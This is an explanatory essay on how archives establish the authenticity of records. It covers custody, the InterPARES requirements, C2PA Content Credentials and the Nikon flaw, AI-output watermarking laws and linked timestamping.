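A record's history of custody is evidence of its authenticity, independent of how the document looks. The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson argued in his 1922 manual of archive administration that "given an unbroken custody, the possibility of forgery is practically nil". If a record passed directly from the office that used it to an archive, and stayed there, outsiders had little chance to tamper with it.

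A keeper's interests also affect how far a record can be trusted. An organisation that still needs a record for its work has a reason to keep it correct. Duranti (2001) argues in *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records* that once the organisation no longer needs the record, someone with no stake in the contents should take over keeping it. She considers uninterrupted physical custody the most secure basis for checking authenticity over the long term.

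An archive shows custody with receipts, registers and storage logs. A record may still be intact after a gap in custody, but the archive needs other evidence of that. If the firm's data manager had kept the only copy of the survey on a home computer for two years, the library would need something like a hash published in 2021 to show that the file had not changed.

### Authentic, reliable and accurate

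A record can pass all these tests and still be wrong. Besides authenticity and reliability, Duranti's *Digital Diplomatics* considers accuracy, or how correct and precise the contents are. An archivist can often judge reliability from the author's competence and the controls on the record's creation, without knowing the facts. The table applies the distinction between reliability and accuracy to some difficult cases.

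| Record | Authentic? | Reliable? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety report signed by an inspector who never visited the reactor | Yes | No | Only by luck |
| An unsigned spreadsheet whose poll totals match those in a 2021 newspaper | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Yes, for the totals |
| A ministry file with an AI summary of public letters that nobody checked | Yes | Only as evidence of what officials were given | Unknown until someone reads the letters |
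| A backdated charter for a gift that really took place | No | Yes, apart from the date | Yes, apart from the date |

The spreadsheet could help the official find the original poll, but the official has no reason to trust the spreadsheet's individual answers, because anyone could have invented answers that add up to the printed totals.

Suppose that in 2026 the ministry receives 4,000 letters about a new reactor. An official has a language model summarise them and puts the summary in the minister's file without reading the letters. The file is a genuine ministry record and good evidence of what the minister saw, but it is poor evidence of what the public thought, because no competent person controlled how the summary was made. The ministry should keep the letters, because without them nobody can find out how accurate the summary was. It should also note in the file which model wrote the summary,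 what instructions it received and whether anyone checked the result.

Charters are a common medieval example of backdating. Rulers often granted land orally, and fires destroyed many written grants. Kastenhofer describes how clerics then backdated new charters to protect rights that were real. She also reports that professors at the University of Vienna backdated oral examinations to fit the dates the university's computer system allowed. A historian who discarded every backdated document would lose some true information.

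Poor record-keeping can make it impossible to separate these qualities. In 1996 a Canadian inquiry into the deployment of troops to Somalia examined logs of messages received at defence headquarters. Some entries were blank, and serial numbers were missing or repeated. Investigators found no proof of tampering but could not rule it out, because the centre that kept the logs had no standard procedures for them, no system audits and ineffective security. The logs had certainly come from the right office, but little else about them could be established. Duranti reports that the inquiry concluded neither it nor future researchers could rely on them.

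### The eight benchmark requirements

Between 1999 and 2002 the international project InterPARES, directed by Duranti, worked out what archivists should require of digital records. MacNeil, who chaired its group on authenticity, sets out the results in *Providing Grounds for Trust II*. Archivists and courts have traditionally presumed that records are authentic if an organisation relied on them in its ordinary work. Digital records are easy to alter, so the project wanted evidence to support that presumption.

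Its eight benchmark requirements, A.1 to A.8, describe how a record's creator, here the polling firm, should have looked after the record. The library, as the preserver, looks for evidence that the firm met the requirements. Under A.1, certain facts about the record must be explicit and stay linked to it. The details of the survey file in these tables are invented.

| Fact required by A.1 | For the survey file |
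|---|---|
| Author, in whose name the record goes out | The polling firm |
| Writer, who composes the contents | The analyst who compiled the answers |
| Originator, whose electronic address produces or sends it | The firm's data manager |
| Addressee | The newspaper that paid for the poll |
| Action or matter | A poll on nuclear power |
| Dates of writing, sending, receipt and filing | Compiled on 17 May 2021, sent and received on 18 May, filed on 20 May |
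| Archival bond, the link to other records of the same activity | A project number shared with the contract and questionnaire |
| Attachments | The codebook, which explains that 1 means "agree" |
| Office handling the matter | The survey department |
| Office responsible for the official copy | The firm's records office |
| Annotations added later | A note from June 2021 about two duplicate interviews |
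| Technical changes | Conversion to a newer file format in 2024 |

The facts up to and including the attachments establish the record's identity, and the last four help to show its integrity. Collecting them takes some care. If the firm had emailed the file to a mailing list, the library would need the list as it stood that day, because members may have joined or left since. The archival bond is easy to overlook, and many of the systems that InterPARES studied did not record it. Without the project number, the library might have a column of ones and twos and be unable to tell which questionnaire they came from.

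The definitions of author and writer fit only a person or organisation. If a language model drafted part of a record, someone filling in the list would have to name the responsible official as the writer, and the list could leave out the model's involvement. An archive can avoid this by recording the model's role separately.

The other seven requirements concern the firm's procedures.

| Requirement | What the creator must have done | At the polling firm |
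|---|---|---|
| A.2 Access privileges | Decided who may create, change, annotate, move or destroy records, and enforced this | Only two data managers could change the file, and a log recorded what they did |
| A.3 Loss and corruption | Set up ways to prevent, discover and correct them | Staff made nightly backups and tested whether they could restore the file |
| A.4 Media and technology | Protected records against decaying media and changes in technology | Staff moved the file to new disks in 2023 and checked it after the 2024 conversion |
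| A.5 Documentary forms | Established the form of record that goes with each procedure | Every data file had one row per respondent and one column per question |
| A.6 Authentication | Where the law or the organisation requires it, specified which records need authenticating, by whom and how | The research director digitally signed each final file |
| A.7 Authoritative record | Where several copies exist, identified the official one | The signed file counted as official, and the analyst's working copy did not |
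| A.8 Transfer of documentation | Where records leave the live system, determined what documentation must go with them | The contract, questionnaire, codebook and interviewer instructions went to the library |

The more of the benchmark requirements the firm met, and the more fully it met them, the stronger the presumption that the file is authentic. If the presumption is weak, the library has to verify the file by other means, such as old backups, a register of outgoing files, the newspaper's copy or forensic analysis. If the firm's log of changes begins only in 2022, for example, the library could check the file against the newspaper's report that 40 per cent of respondents favoured nuclear power. A match would support the file's authenticity, but someone could still have swapped answers between respondents without changing that percentage.

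Many of the organisations in the study would have done badly. They relied mainly on passwords, editing restrictions, audit trails and whole-system backups, and MacNeil says their confidence was often "clearly misplaced".

A digital signature helps meet requirement A.6 but does not replace the other requirements. Duranti compares it to a medieval seal, because it declares a record authentic at one moment. Content Credentials, which are signed provenance information, do something similar for media files, but neither method proves what happened to a record or file before it was signed.

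An official declaration can give legal force even to a known forgery, but it can't make the forgery authentic. In 1358–59 Duke Rudolf IV of Austria commissioned charters to raise his family's rank, supported by supposed grants from Caesar and Nero. The scholar Petrarch pronounced them forgeries. Kastenhofer recounts that a later emperor from the same family nevertheless confirmed them in 1453, which made the privileges in them law.

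### Why nobody can preserve a digital record

Secure storage can protect a parchment for centuries, but it is not enough for a data file. The InterPARES researchers concluded that "it is only possible to preserve the ability to reproduce the record". A disk stores bits, and a person can read the record only when software turns those bits into words, numbers or pictures.

Suppose the survey file stores "agree" as 1 and "disagree" as 2, with the meanings in a separate codebook. In 2031 the library's new software pairs the file with the codebook of another survey, in which 1 means "disagree" and 2 means "agree". If 40 per cent of respondents had agreed and the rest disagreed, the official will read that 60 per cent supported nuclear power. The file itself is unchanged, so its hash still matches. Converting the file to a new format, however, can change the hash while leaving every answer correct.

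The keeper therefore has to protect the whole process of storing, retrieving and displaying the record. InterPARES called this an unbroken "chain of preservation". Duranti distinguishes refreshing, which copies a record to a new medium of the same type, from migration, which moves it to different technology. Refreshing can give a complete copy, but migration always loses something.

Before each migration, the keeper has to decide which parts of the record must be preserved. For an email, the text, names and date may be enough. For a map, the colours must be kept too. For the survey file, the library must keep every answer, the question wording and the meanings of the codes, but it can probably do without the original font. The keeper cannot leave this work until someone asks for the record. Duranti describes German archivists trying to rescue thousands of East German computer files after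 the documentation had disappeared and the storage media had deteriorated.

InterPARES set three baseline requirements for the preserver. The library must meet all three before it can vouch for its copies, whereas the benchmark requirements need not all be met.

| Requirement | What the preserver must show | At the library |
|---|---|---|
| B.1 Controls over transfer, maintenance and reproduction | Custody is unbroken, security procedures are in place and monitored, and copying leaves the content and required form unchanged | Staff register the file on arrival, restrict access and compare all the answers before and after a conversion |
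| B.2 Documentation of reproduction | The date and person responsible, how the copy relates to the record received, the effects of copying, and any known faults, which users must be able to see | A note says who converted the file in 2029, confirms that every answer survived and warns that coloured highlighting did not |
| B.3 Archival description | The record's legal, organisational, procedural and documentary background, and its changes since creation | The catalogue explains who commissioned the poll and why, and lists the conversions of 2024 and 2029 |

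The note under B.2 should also mention any AI tool that took part in the conversion.

A trusted keeper must also have no reason to alter the records. The ministry's library may have trouble showing this, since the ministry might want nuclear power to look popular. A sceptic could remain unconvinced even if the library met every technical requirement, which is a good reason to place a copy with an outside institution.

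### How much context is enough?

In her later article, MacNeil criticised the project's approach, quoting the literary theorist Jonathan Culler's remark that "context is boundless". Any description of a record's context can need more context. For the 2021 survey, the context could include the questionnaire and gas prices, but also a reactor accident in the news or what interviewers said at the door.

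The InterPARES researchers divided context into broad categories such as "technological", but did not break these down far enough. Several organisations said they relied on audit trails, which log what people do to a record. The researchers had not collected enough detail about the trails' contents to judge whether that trust was justified.

Archivists can choose a sensible limit even though no natural one exists. MacNeil asks them to give defensible reasons for what they keep and an honest account of their compromises. The library might keep any information whose absence could change how a reader understands the answers. Even this rule can fail, because some records, such as interviewers' travel receipts, look irrelevant until someone suspects the interviewers of making up the interviews at home.

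Later archivists have largely stopped treating a record's description as final. Pacheco, Guardado Da Silva and Vieira De Freitas (2023), in *A metadata model for authenticity in digital archival descriptions*, argue that context changes and that descriptions reflect their writers' choices. They also say that some change to a digital record is inevitable, so archivists have to verify its integrity through a preserved log of changes. An archive can follow their reasoning by adding to its descriptions over time and keeping the old versions.

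### Forgeries inside archives

Jenkinson's confidence in custody seems less justified now that several forgeries have been found inside respected archives. Kastenhofer gives the example of a pardon that Abraham Lincoln signed on 14 April 1864. An amateur historian admitted in 2011 that he had changed the year to 1865, which made the pardon appear to be one of Lincoln's last acts before his assassination. The US National Archives had displayed the document. The deception was discovered because an archivist noticed that the final digit was unusually dark.

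In Britain, the fraudster John Drewe placed false documents in the archives of the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum between 1986 and 1996 to create ownership histories for forged paintings, which he then sold. Archives guarded against theft but paid little attention to what visitors might bring in, and researchers tended to trust a paper because it was in an official file. Forged papers in the UK National Archives, exposed in 2005, supported a story that the British government had assassinated the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler.

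Kastenhofer concludes that archives cannot guarantee authenticity, and proposes that they label records by how far they are assumed to be authentic. This seems right for doubtful items, but the staff of a large archive could not inspect every page to label it. Custody still has value despite her examples. In each one, a visitor got past the controls, so custody was not unbroken in Jenkinson's sense, but the archives did not know that. InterPARES promised only a strong probability of authenticity, and its requirement for monitored security addresses some of the weaknesses that Drewe exploited. Nobody knows how common such forgeries are, because the successful ones still look like ordinary records.

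### Social media and other changing records

The InterPARES model suits office records better than social media. It defines a record as having a fixed form, stable content, links to other records and an identifiable context. A record must also be part of some action and involve an author, a writer and an addressee. The researchers examined 22 electronic systems, including databases for student records, patents and land use, and found that only 12 contained records by this definition. MacNeil points out that when the early rounds went badly, the researchers started choosing systems more likely to fit the model instead of changing it.

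The research predates modern social media, but a social media feed would fit even less well than those databases. A program assembles the feed for each user, posts disappear, and like counts change while the user is looking at them.

MacNeil still defends the model as an ideal type, the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified picture that researchers compare with real cases. She thinks the project went wrong by treating the model as a description of what records ought to be. Comparing a saved feed with the model can help an archivist see what the feed lacks, such as the name of the account that viewed it or the time of viewing.

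Duranti's *Digital Diplomatics* allows a record to vary somewhat. An interactive document can count as a record if its data are fixed and the same request always produces the same result. A table that users can also view as a pie chart meets these conditions. A weather site whose data and rules of presentation keep changing is only a "potential record" until its creator fixes it in a stable form.

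Many chatbot answers are potential records in this sense, because the same question can produce a different answer a minute later. The library's monthly copies of such answers are its own records. With each copy, it needs to save the date, the model's name, the exact question and the account it used. The copies are then good evidence of what the library received, but not of what other users received. The company's logs could show that, if the company kept them and agreed to hand them over.

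## Recording origin when content is made

An archivist can trace an old photograph much more easily if the camera recorded its origin when it took the picture. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes an open standard for recording this information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the standard draws on two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and the BBC and Microsoft's Project Origin. A file that follows the standard carries its signed provenance information as Content Credentials. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera that could add them.

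### From the camera to the reader

Suppose that in October 2026 a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a crowd protesting outside a reactor, and that in 2031 the energy official wants to use the picture as evidence of the protest's size. Three parties add information to the file along the way.

| Stage | Information added | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A camera created the file, with the model, time and place | The camera |
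| Editing | Someone opened the camera's file, cropped it and darkened the edges | The editing program |
| Publication | The newspaper published the picture and removed the place | The newspaper |

When a camera takes a picture, its software writes a set of statements, which C2PA calls assertions. The standard defines 20 kinds but requires only two. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the statements to the file. The entry for "created" also gives the type of source, so a reader can tell a camera's picture from an AI-generated one.

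The software calculates a hash of the file to tie the assertions to the picture. It leaves out the space where the credentials will go, because adding them would otherwise change the hash. It then creates a claim, which links the assertions to the signer, and signs it with the camera's secret key. The camera embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the file as a manifest. If someone later paints extra people into the crowd, the file will no longer match the hash, and if they change the recorded time, that assertion will no longer match the signed claim.

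Cropping the picture produces a different file with a different hash, so the editing program has to add a second manifest, which lists the camera's file as an "ingredient". The program checks the camera's manifest, records the result and keeps that manifest alongside its own. A reader who has only the cropped picture cannot repeat the check, because the camera's hash was computed from the uncropped file. An archive should therefore ask the newspaper for the uncropped original too.

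The newspaper removes the location before publication to protect people in the picture. C2PA's guidance for software developers allows this, but the new manifest has to show that something is missing.

The official can then open the published picture on a free checking site. The site recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks up the certificate of the latest signer. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the content or the credentials. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list of trusted signers. The third result is that the site finds no credentials.

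### Who may sign

A picture that a forger signs with a home-made key can still count as valid. To be trusted, a camera or program needs a certificate from an issuer on C2PA's list of accepted issuers. Web browsers use similar lists to decide which sites are secure, but C2PA keeps its own because vouching for the origin of media is a different problem (C2PA, 2025). C2PA has a second list for services that issue timestamps.

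Since June 2025 C2PA has also run a conformance programme for certificate issuers and for products that create or check credentials. A manufacturer signs a legal agreement, supplies evidence that its product meets the requirements, and then appears on a public list. The certificate issuer records a security level in the product's certificate, based on how well the product protects its key and the software that writes the manifest.

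Security levels matter because a secure chip may stop anyone from copying a camera's key but will still sign whatever the camera's software sends it, including a falsehood. On an ordinary computer, the owner can replace the software that sends data to the chip. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) have most confidence in credentials created in a secure data centre. They consider phones easier to protect than personal computers, because a phone can report whether someone has interfered with its software. They think conventional offline cameras cannot give high-confidence results unless the hardware includes a protected zone for assembling and signing the manifest.

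Microsoft sells data-centre services and helped to found C2PA, but independent work supports its caution about devices. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image with valid credentials from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security level C2PA has defined.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that C2PA's conformance programme relies largely on manufacturers' own statements and doesn't examine a product's source code or how it works. They also found that two approved checkers can disagree about the same picture. This is hard to reconcile with C2PA's claim to buyers that a listing is an independent sign that a product follows the standard correctly. The team studied version 0.1 of the programme, so C2PA may have tightened it since.

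### Finding the record again after an upload

Many people will see the protest picture in a friend's post instead of on the newspaper's site. Social media platforms often resize pictures, which changes the hash, and remove embedded information. According to C2PA's security guidance, the standard does not protect against someone removing a manifest completely.

C2PA calls a hash a hard binding because it matches only one exact file. The standard also allows soft bindings, which lead from an altered copy back to a manifest in an online store. One kind is an invisible watermark. Software hides a short identifier in an image by changing its pixels very slightly, and a decoder reads the identifier and looks up the manifest. Google's SynthID is a well-known family of watermarks for AI output.

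The other kind of soft binding is a fingerprint, a number calculated from a picture's general appearance, so that similar pictures have similar fingerprints. Music-recognition apps use the same idea to identify a song from a few seconds of sound. The newspaper stores the fingerprint with the manifest, and a search compares it with the copy's fingerprint.

The table combines the strengths and weaknesses described by Young and colleagues and in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials*.

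| What happens to the picture | Manifest and hash | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file exactly | Both survive | Survives | Still matches |
| A platform removes the manifest and changes nothing else | The manifest is lost, but a stored copy would match | Survives | Still matches |
| A platform resizes the picture | The hash no longer matches | Usually survives | Usually matches |
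| Someone takes a screenshot | Both are lost | Usually survives | Usually matches |
| A skilled attacker tries to break the link | Easy to remove, hard to forge | Possible to remove or forge | Possible to alter the picture until it no longer matches |

A watermark can hold only a little information, and a fingerprint can match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends using them together. The search reads the watermark, retrieves the manifest and then compares the fingerprints, in case someone has copied the watermark onto another picture. If only a fingerprint is available, a person should check the match.

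A recovered manifest describes the original, so it cannot fully verify the copy. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from the three methods and found that 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, the hash matched, either in the embedded manifest or in a stored one found through a watermark. A screenshot fails this test, but the official can still use the recovered manifest to find the newspaper's original and compare the two by eye. Recovering the manifest doesn't by itself rule out that someone erased a banner from the copy.

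The methods can also contradict each other. An attacker might replace an AI-generated picture's manifest with one that describes it as a photograph, while the AI company's watermark is still in the pixels. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines such conflicts. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a conflict can be useful because it gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

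### What a valid credential proves

If the protest picture has trusted credentials, the official knows which camera's key signed the original, which program edited it, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since the last signature. This is good evidence that the file is authentic, but it doesn't prove that the crowd was there.

A forger could display an AI-generated picture of a protest on a large, sharp monitor and photograph it with a genuine camera. Everything in the manifest would be correct, including the time and the fact that a camera captured the image. The result would be an authentic photograph of a screen, which would mislead only people who assume that whatever a photograph shows happened in front of the camera. The official might notice that the recorded location is an office building, or that the camera's distance measurements, if it made any, show a flat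 surface. A photographer can also mislead without a screen, by choosing an angle that makes 30 people look like a crowd. C2PA says that Content Credentials do not include a judgment about whether the information in them is true.

Even a signed file may contain unprotected information. The standard lets manufacturers exclude parts of a file from the hash so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone excludes the location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of its pictures, and an approved checker displayed the false location without reporting tampering. Someone could change the recorded location of the protest to another reactor in the same way.

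Accurate credentials can mislead too. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph of a protest, such as removing a speck of litter. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a website reduces this record to the label "AI", readers may dismiss the protest as invented. Showing which part changed, next to a thumbnail of the original, would prevent most of the confusion. The standard can already record the affected area, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

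C2PA advises people to be cautious about files without credentials. Caution is reasonable with any unfamiliar picture, but at present missing credentials give almost no extra reason for it. Suppose that 60 per cent of the pictures of an event are genuine, that 2 per cent of the genuine ones still have a camera's credentials when they reach the reader, and that no fake has them. A picture without credentials is then 59.5 per cent likely to be genuine, barely less than before. If 90 per cent of genuine pictures kept their credentials, that likelihood would fall to 13 per cent.

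Wider use would therefore make missing credentials more informative, but it would disadvantage people who cannot add them. Young and colleagues expect that readers may come to distrust pictures without credentials, and warn that this could discredit footage of atrocities when the witnesses had no suitable device.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon (2025) announced its Authenticity Service for the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a serious flaw. The camera's multiple-exposure mode overlays two pictures, and the first could come from a camera without Content Credentials. Horshack took the second with the lens cap on, so it was black, and the Z6III signed what was effectively the other camera's picture. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), the result passed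 the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check.

That first picture was a photograph of a screenshot. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later had the camera sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. Both signatures were genuine, but in the second case the information was false, because a model rather than a camera had made the image.

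Nikon suspended the service and told registered users in September that it would revoke, or invalidate, every certificate it had issued. Pictures signed with a revoked certificate should fail the check, but only if the checking software looks up whether the certificate is still valid, and the available tools did not do this by default. Cameras that their owners had not connected to Nikon's online service could also keep signing new pictures.

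Golaszewski and colleagues date Nikon's revocation of the certificate to November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checker still showed a Z6III's signature on an AI image as valid. Another checker, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid, and neither checker reported the revocation.

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because asking an issuer about a certificate reveals which one someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that checkers instead download the whole list of revoked certificates, which would reveal less. The standard forbids this, which they consider a mistake.

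Revocation also harms honest photographers, because anyone who had used the new feature to photograph a real protest in early September 2025 lost their proof. An archive that holds such a picture should keep the credentials, add a note about the revocation and look for other evidence, such as the photographer's neighbouring shots from the same day.

Golaszewski and colleagues found other flaws, including signing times that an attacker can replace and credentials that stop working as certificates expire, which is a problem for digital signatures in general. C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggested changes, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence. Their advice seems right when credentials would be the only evidence, but an archive can still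 keep them as one check among several, because even an imperfect signature makes some forgeries harder.

### Adoption in 2026

In February, C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. This figure probably counts the people and organisations that have joined the movement, whether or not they use the standard. In July, C2PA reported more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates who support the standard, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* puts the size of the Initiative's own community at more than 6,000.

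The number of products that have passed the conformance programme is a more demanding measure. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. This count leaves out products whose makers have not applied, and a single consumer product, such as Google's Pixel 10, can reach a very large number of people. Sony has added credentials to a professional video camera, the PXW-Z300.

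None of these figures measures how often credentials reach a reader. C2PA gives LinkedIn and YouTube as examples of platforms that display them, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that most ways of uploading a file remove its credentials. Young and colleagues add that platforms differ greatly in what they show.

An independent test could settle much of this. Researchers would upload the same 100 signed pictures to each platform, download them and count how many still had a manifest. They would separately count how many appeared with a label that ordinary users could see, since a platform can read a manifest, show a label and then delete the manifest. Losses at each stage multiply. If 30 per cent of news pictures started with credentials, platforms kept a fifth of those, and one reader in ten looked at them, readers would see credentials in 6 of every 1,000 viewings.

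### Photographers who need anonymity

The photographer at the reactor may have good reasons to stay anonymous. C2PA's core standard no longer specifies how a file should identify people, but other rules and software can still add names. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) examines the standard as a new source of data about people, including its connections to identity systems and external stores of manifests.

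*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses software that adds Content Credentials because her foreign distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later wants to give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but the credentials could identify her even though she has not used AI.

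Removing the photographer's name may not be enough to protect privacy. The time and camera model can narrow the search to a few people, and if a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, one picture published under the photographer's name reveals who took the others. A thumbnail of the original might still show a face that the photographer cropped out. Watermarks can also lead someone with a stripped copy back to the information that the photographer thought was gone.

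The Content Authenticity Initiative accepts that a photojournalist concerned about privacy may not want to store anything online, and suggests carefully controlling who handles the photo between the camera and the publisher instead. A newspaper could keep the camera's signed file in a closed archive and publish a copy that only the newspaper has signed. Readers in 2026 would have to trust the newspaper, but a historian could examine the original decades later, once it no longer endangers anyone.

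### Libraries and archives

Most of what libraries and archives hold is older than the standard. C2PA's guidance suggests they store manifests for these items separately, without altering the files. The ministry's library could scan a 1986 photograph of the reactor and sign a manifest that gives the scan's hash, the print's catalogue number and the history of who has held the print.

This signature would show what the library held and believed in 2027, but dating the photograph to 1986 would still depend on custody and the older tests of authenticity. It would also let readers who find the picture elsewhere check whether it matches the library's copy.

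The standard also covers PDFs, common office documents and, since version 2.3, plain text. The library could therefore sign the questionnaire and codebook of the 2021 survey as well as its photographs.

Websites can lose information about origin even when an institution has it. Maurice van Loon found that Dutch heritage sites might show a photographer's name on the page, but the name was lost when someone downloaded the photograph. *Drupal Image Attribution and Content Credentials* (van Loon and Jason, 2026) describes two add-ons that van Loon wrote to handle attribution and provenance in Drupal, software that many websites run on. A library should test its own site the same way, by downloading a few pictures and checking what information about their origin remains in the files.

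### Laws on marking and labelling

European lawmakers have concentrated on marking AI output. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. That extension has ended, so the requirement now covers older systems too.

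Other parts of Article 50 require people and organisations that use AI systems to disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The deadline for these duties was not extended. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

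The law does not require anyone to mark content already in circulation before 2 August 2026, though the European Commission recommends doing so where possible, as the law firm Cobalt notes. The official in 2031 will therefore learn nothing from the lack of a mark on an article from 2025.

A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. The European Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission reports that about half of them were small and recent companies. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, and MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations and sign EU's AI labeling* (2026) also lists OpenAI. Signatories promise to follow the code, but signing does not show that their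 marks remain after content is uploaded.

California's AI Transparency Act goes further by also covering platforms and cameras. Young and colleagues describe the act as it stood in January 2026, when legislators were still amending it.

| Starting date | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Add a hidden mark with the provider, system version and date, offer users a visible label, and provide a public detection tool |
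| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follow recognised standards, keep them where feasible and show them to users |
| January 2027 | Sites that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders sold in the state | Give users the option of adding provenance data |

Anthropic already offers a public tool, Anthropic's *Check if content is made with Claude*, that looks for signs that its models made a file.

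The rule for platforms could help records the most, because it addresses the stage where many credentials disappear. But Young and colleagues worry that its wording would also cover older, unsigned camera information, which anyone can edit. A platform might then present a false date as though it were secure. They also think one of the law's aims, to have marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", is not technically achievable.

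### Marking AI output and certifying genuine records

Marking is hardest for text. In one simple kind of text watermark, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words. They make up about 50 per cent of ordinary writing. Suppose they make up 60 per cent of marked text. Ordinary writing reaches 60 per cent by chance in only about one in 25,000 passages of 400 words, but in about one in five replies of 25 words. SynthID uses a more elaborate version for text. Young and colleagues report that all such methods work less well on short passages and that paraphrasing can defeat them.

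A system of marks also depends on the cooperation of people who may want to deceive. Suppose that 40 per cent of pictures are AI-generated and half of those have a readable mark. The marks are of some use, because the chance that a picture is AI-generated falls from 40 to 25 per cent if it has no mark. But a determined forger can remove the mark or use an open model that never adds one, so the lack of a mark does not help readers rule out the forgeries that matter most.

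Software that looks for traces of AI without relying on marks can help, but it also makes mistakes. Young and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's own detectors may be about 95 per cent accurate when the image generator is known and nobody is trying to evade detection. They warn that as a detector improves, its remaining mistakes can do more damage because people will trust it more.

Certifying genuine records relies on people who want to be believed and so have a reason to make the effort. If a platform removes the mark from an AI-generated picture, the fake may pass as real, but if it removes the credentials from the protest photograph, the newspaper can still produce the signed original. Young and colleagues conclude that a signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against claims that genuine media are fake. They are most hopeful about signatures from secure equipment,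 and the Nikon case shows why the equipment needs to be secure.

Marks on AI output are still worth keeping because a researcher in 2031 could count them in a random sample of saved web pages to estimate how much machine-written text people had been reading. The estimate would be a minimum, since some marks will have disappeared and some models never added any. An archive that saves pages for this purpose should keep the files exactly as it received them, because converting or resizing them could destroy the marks.

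## Proving a record's date and that it has not changed

A camera or newspaper that signs a file can include a date, but a dishonest signer can falsify it. To pass off a file from 2029 as its 2021 original, the polling firm could set a computer's clock back eight years and sign the file with an old key. A timestamp guards against this because it is evidence from an outside party that a file existed no later than a stated time.

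### Linking each timestamp to the next

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) uses the laboratory notebook as its model. An inventor writes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves none blank. Anyone who later adds or removes a page will probably leave physical traces, but changing a digital file leaves no traces of this kind.

The simplest way to establish a record's date is to deposit a copy with a service that notes the date. But the service could read the file, would have to store it, and might lose it. It could also lie about the date to help a customer. Sending only the file's hash keeps the contents private. If the service then signs the hash together with the time and returns the result, it doesn't need to store anything. A dishonest service could still sign a false date.

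Haber and Stornetta dealt with this by linking the certificates. Suppose the ministry's library makes request number 501. Its certificate includes the hash from request 500, and the next customer's certificate will include the library's hash. The service also tells the library who made request 502, so a sceptic can ask that customer for their certificate, then the holder of number 503, and so on. The service cannot give the library's file a later date, because it doesn't yet have the requests that will come just before that date. It cannot give a new file an earlier date either, because other customers already hold the certificates that would have to contain the file's hash.

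A service could invent a chain of customers so long that any sceptic would give up checking it, as the 1991 paper acknowledged. Mike Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later demonstrated a collusion attack on the scheme. Publishing part of the chain makes such fraud much harder. The timestamping company Surety says in *Our Technology* that it prints a hash summarising its records in The New York Times every week. Every bit of the printed hash depends on every request since 1995, according to Haber, as quoted in NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*. An invented chain would not produce that hash.

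Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* says that customers can check a timestamp against the newspaper without Surety's help, and that libraries around the world keep copies. This matters for a record that may be needed after the company is gone. The legal blog Letters Blogatory adds that a mass-printed hash is much harder to alter than one on a website, but only helps people who look it up.

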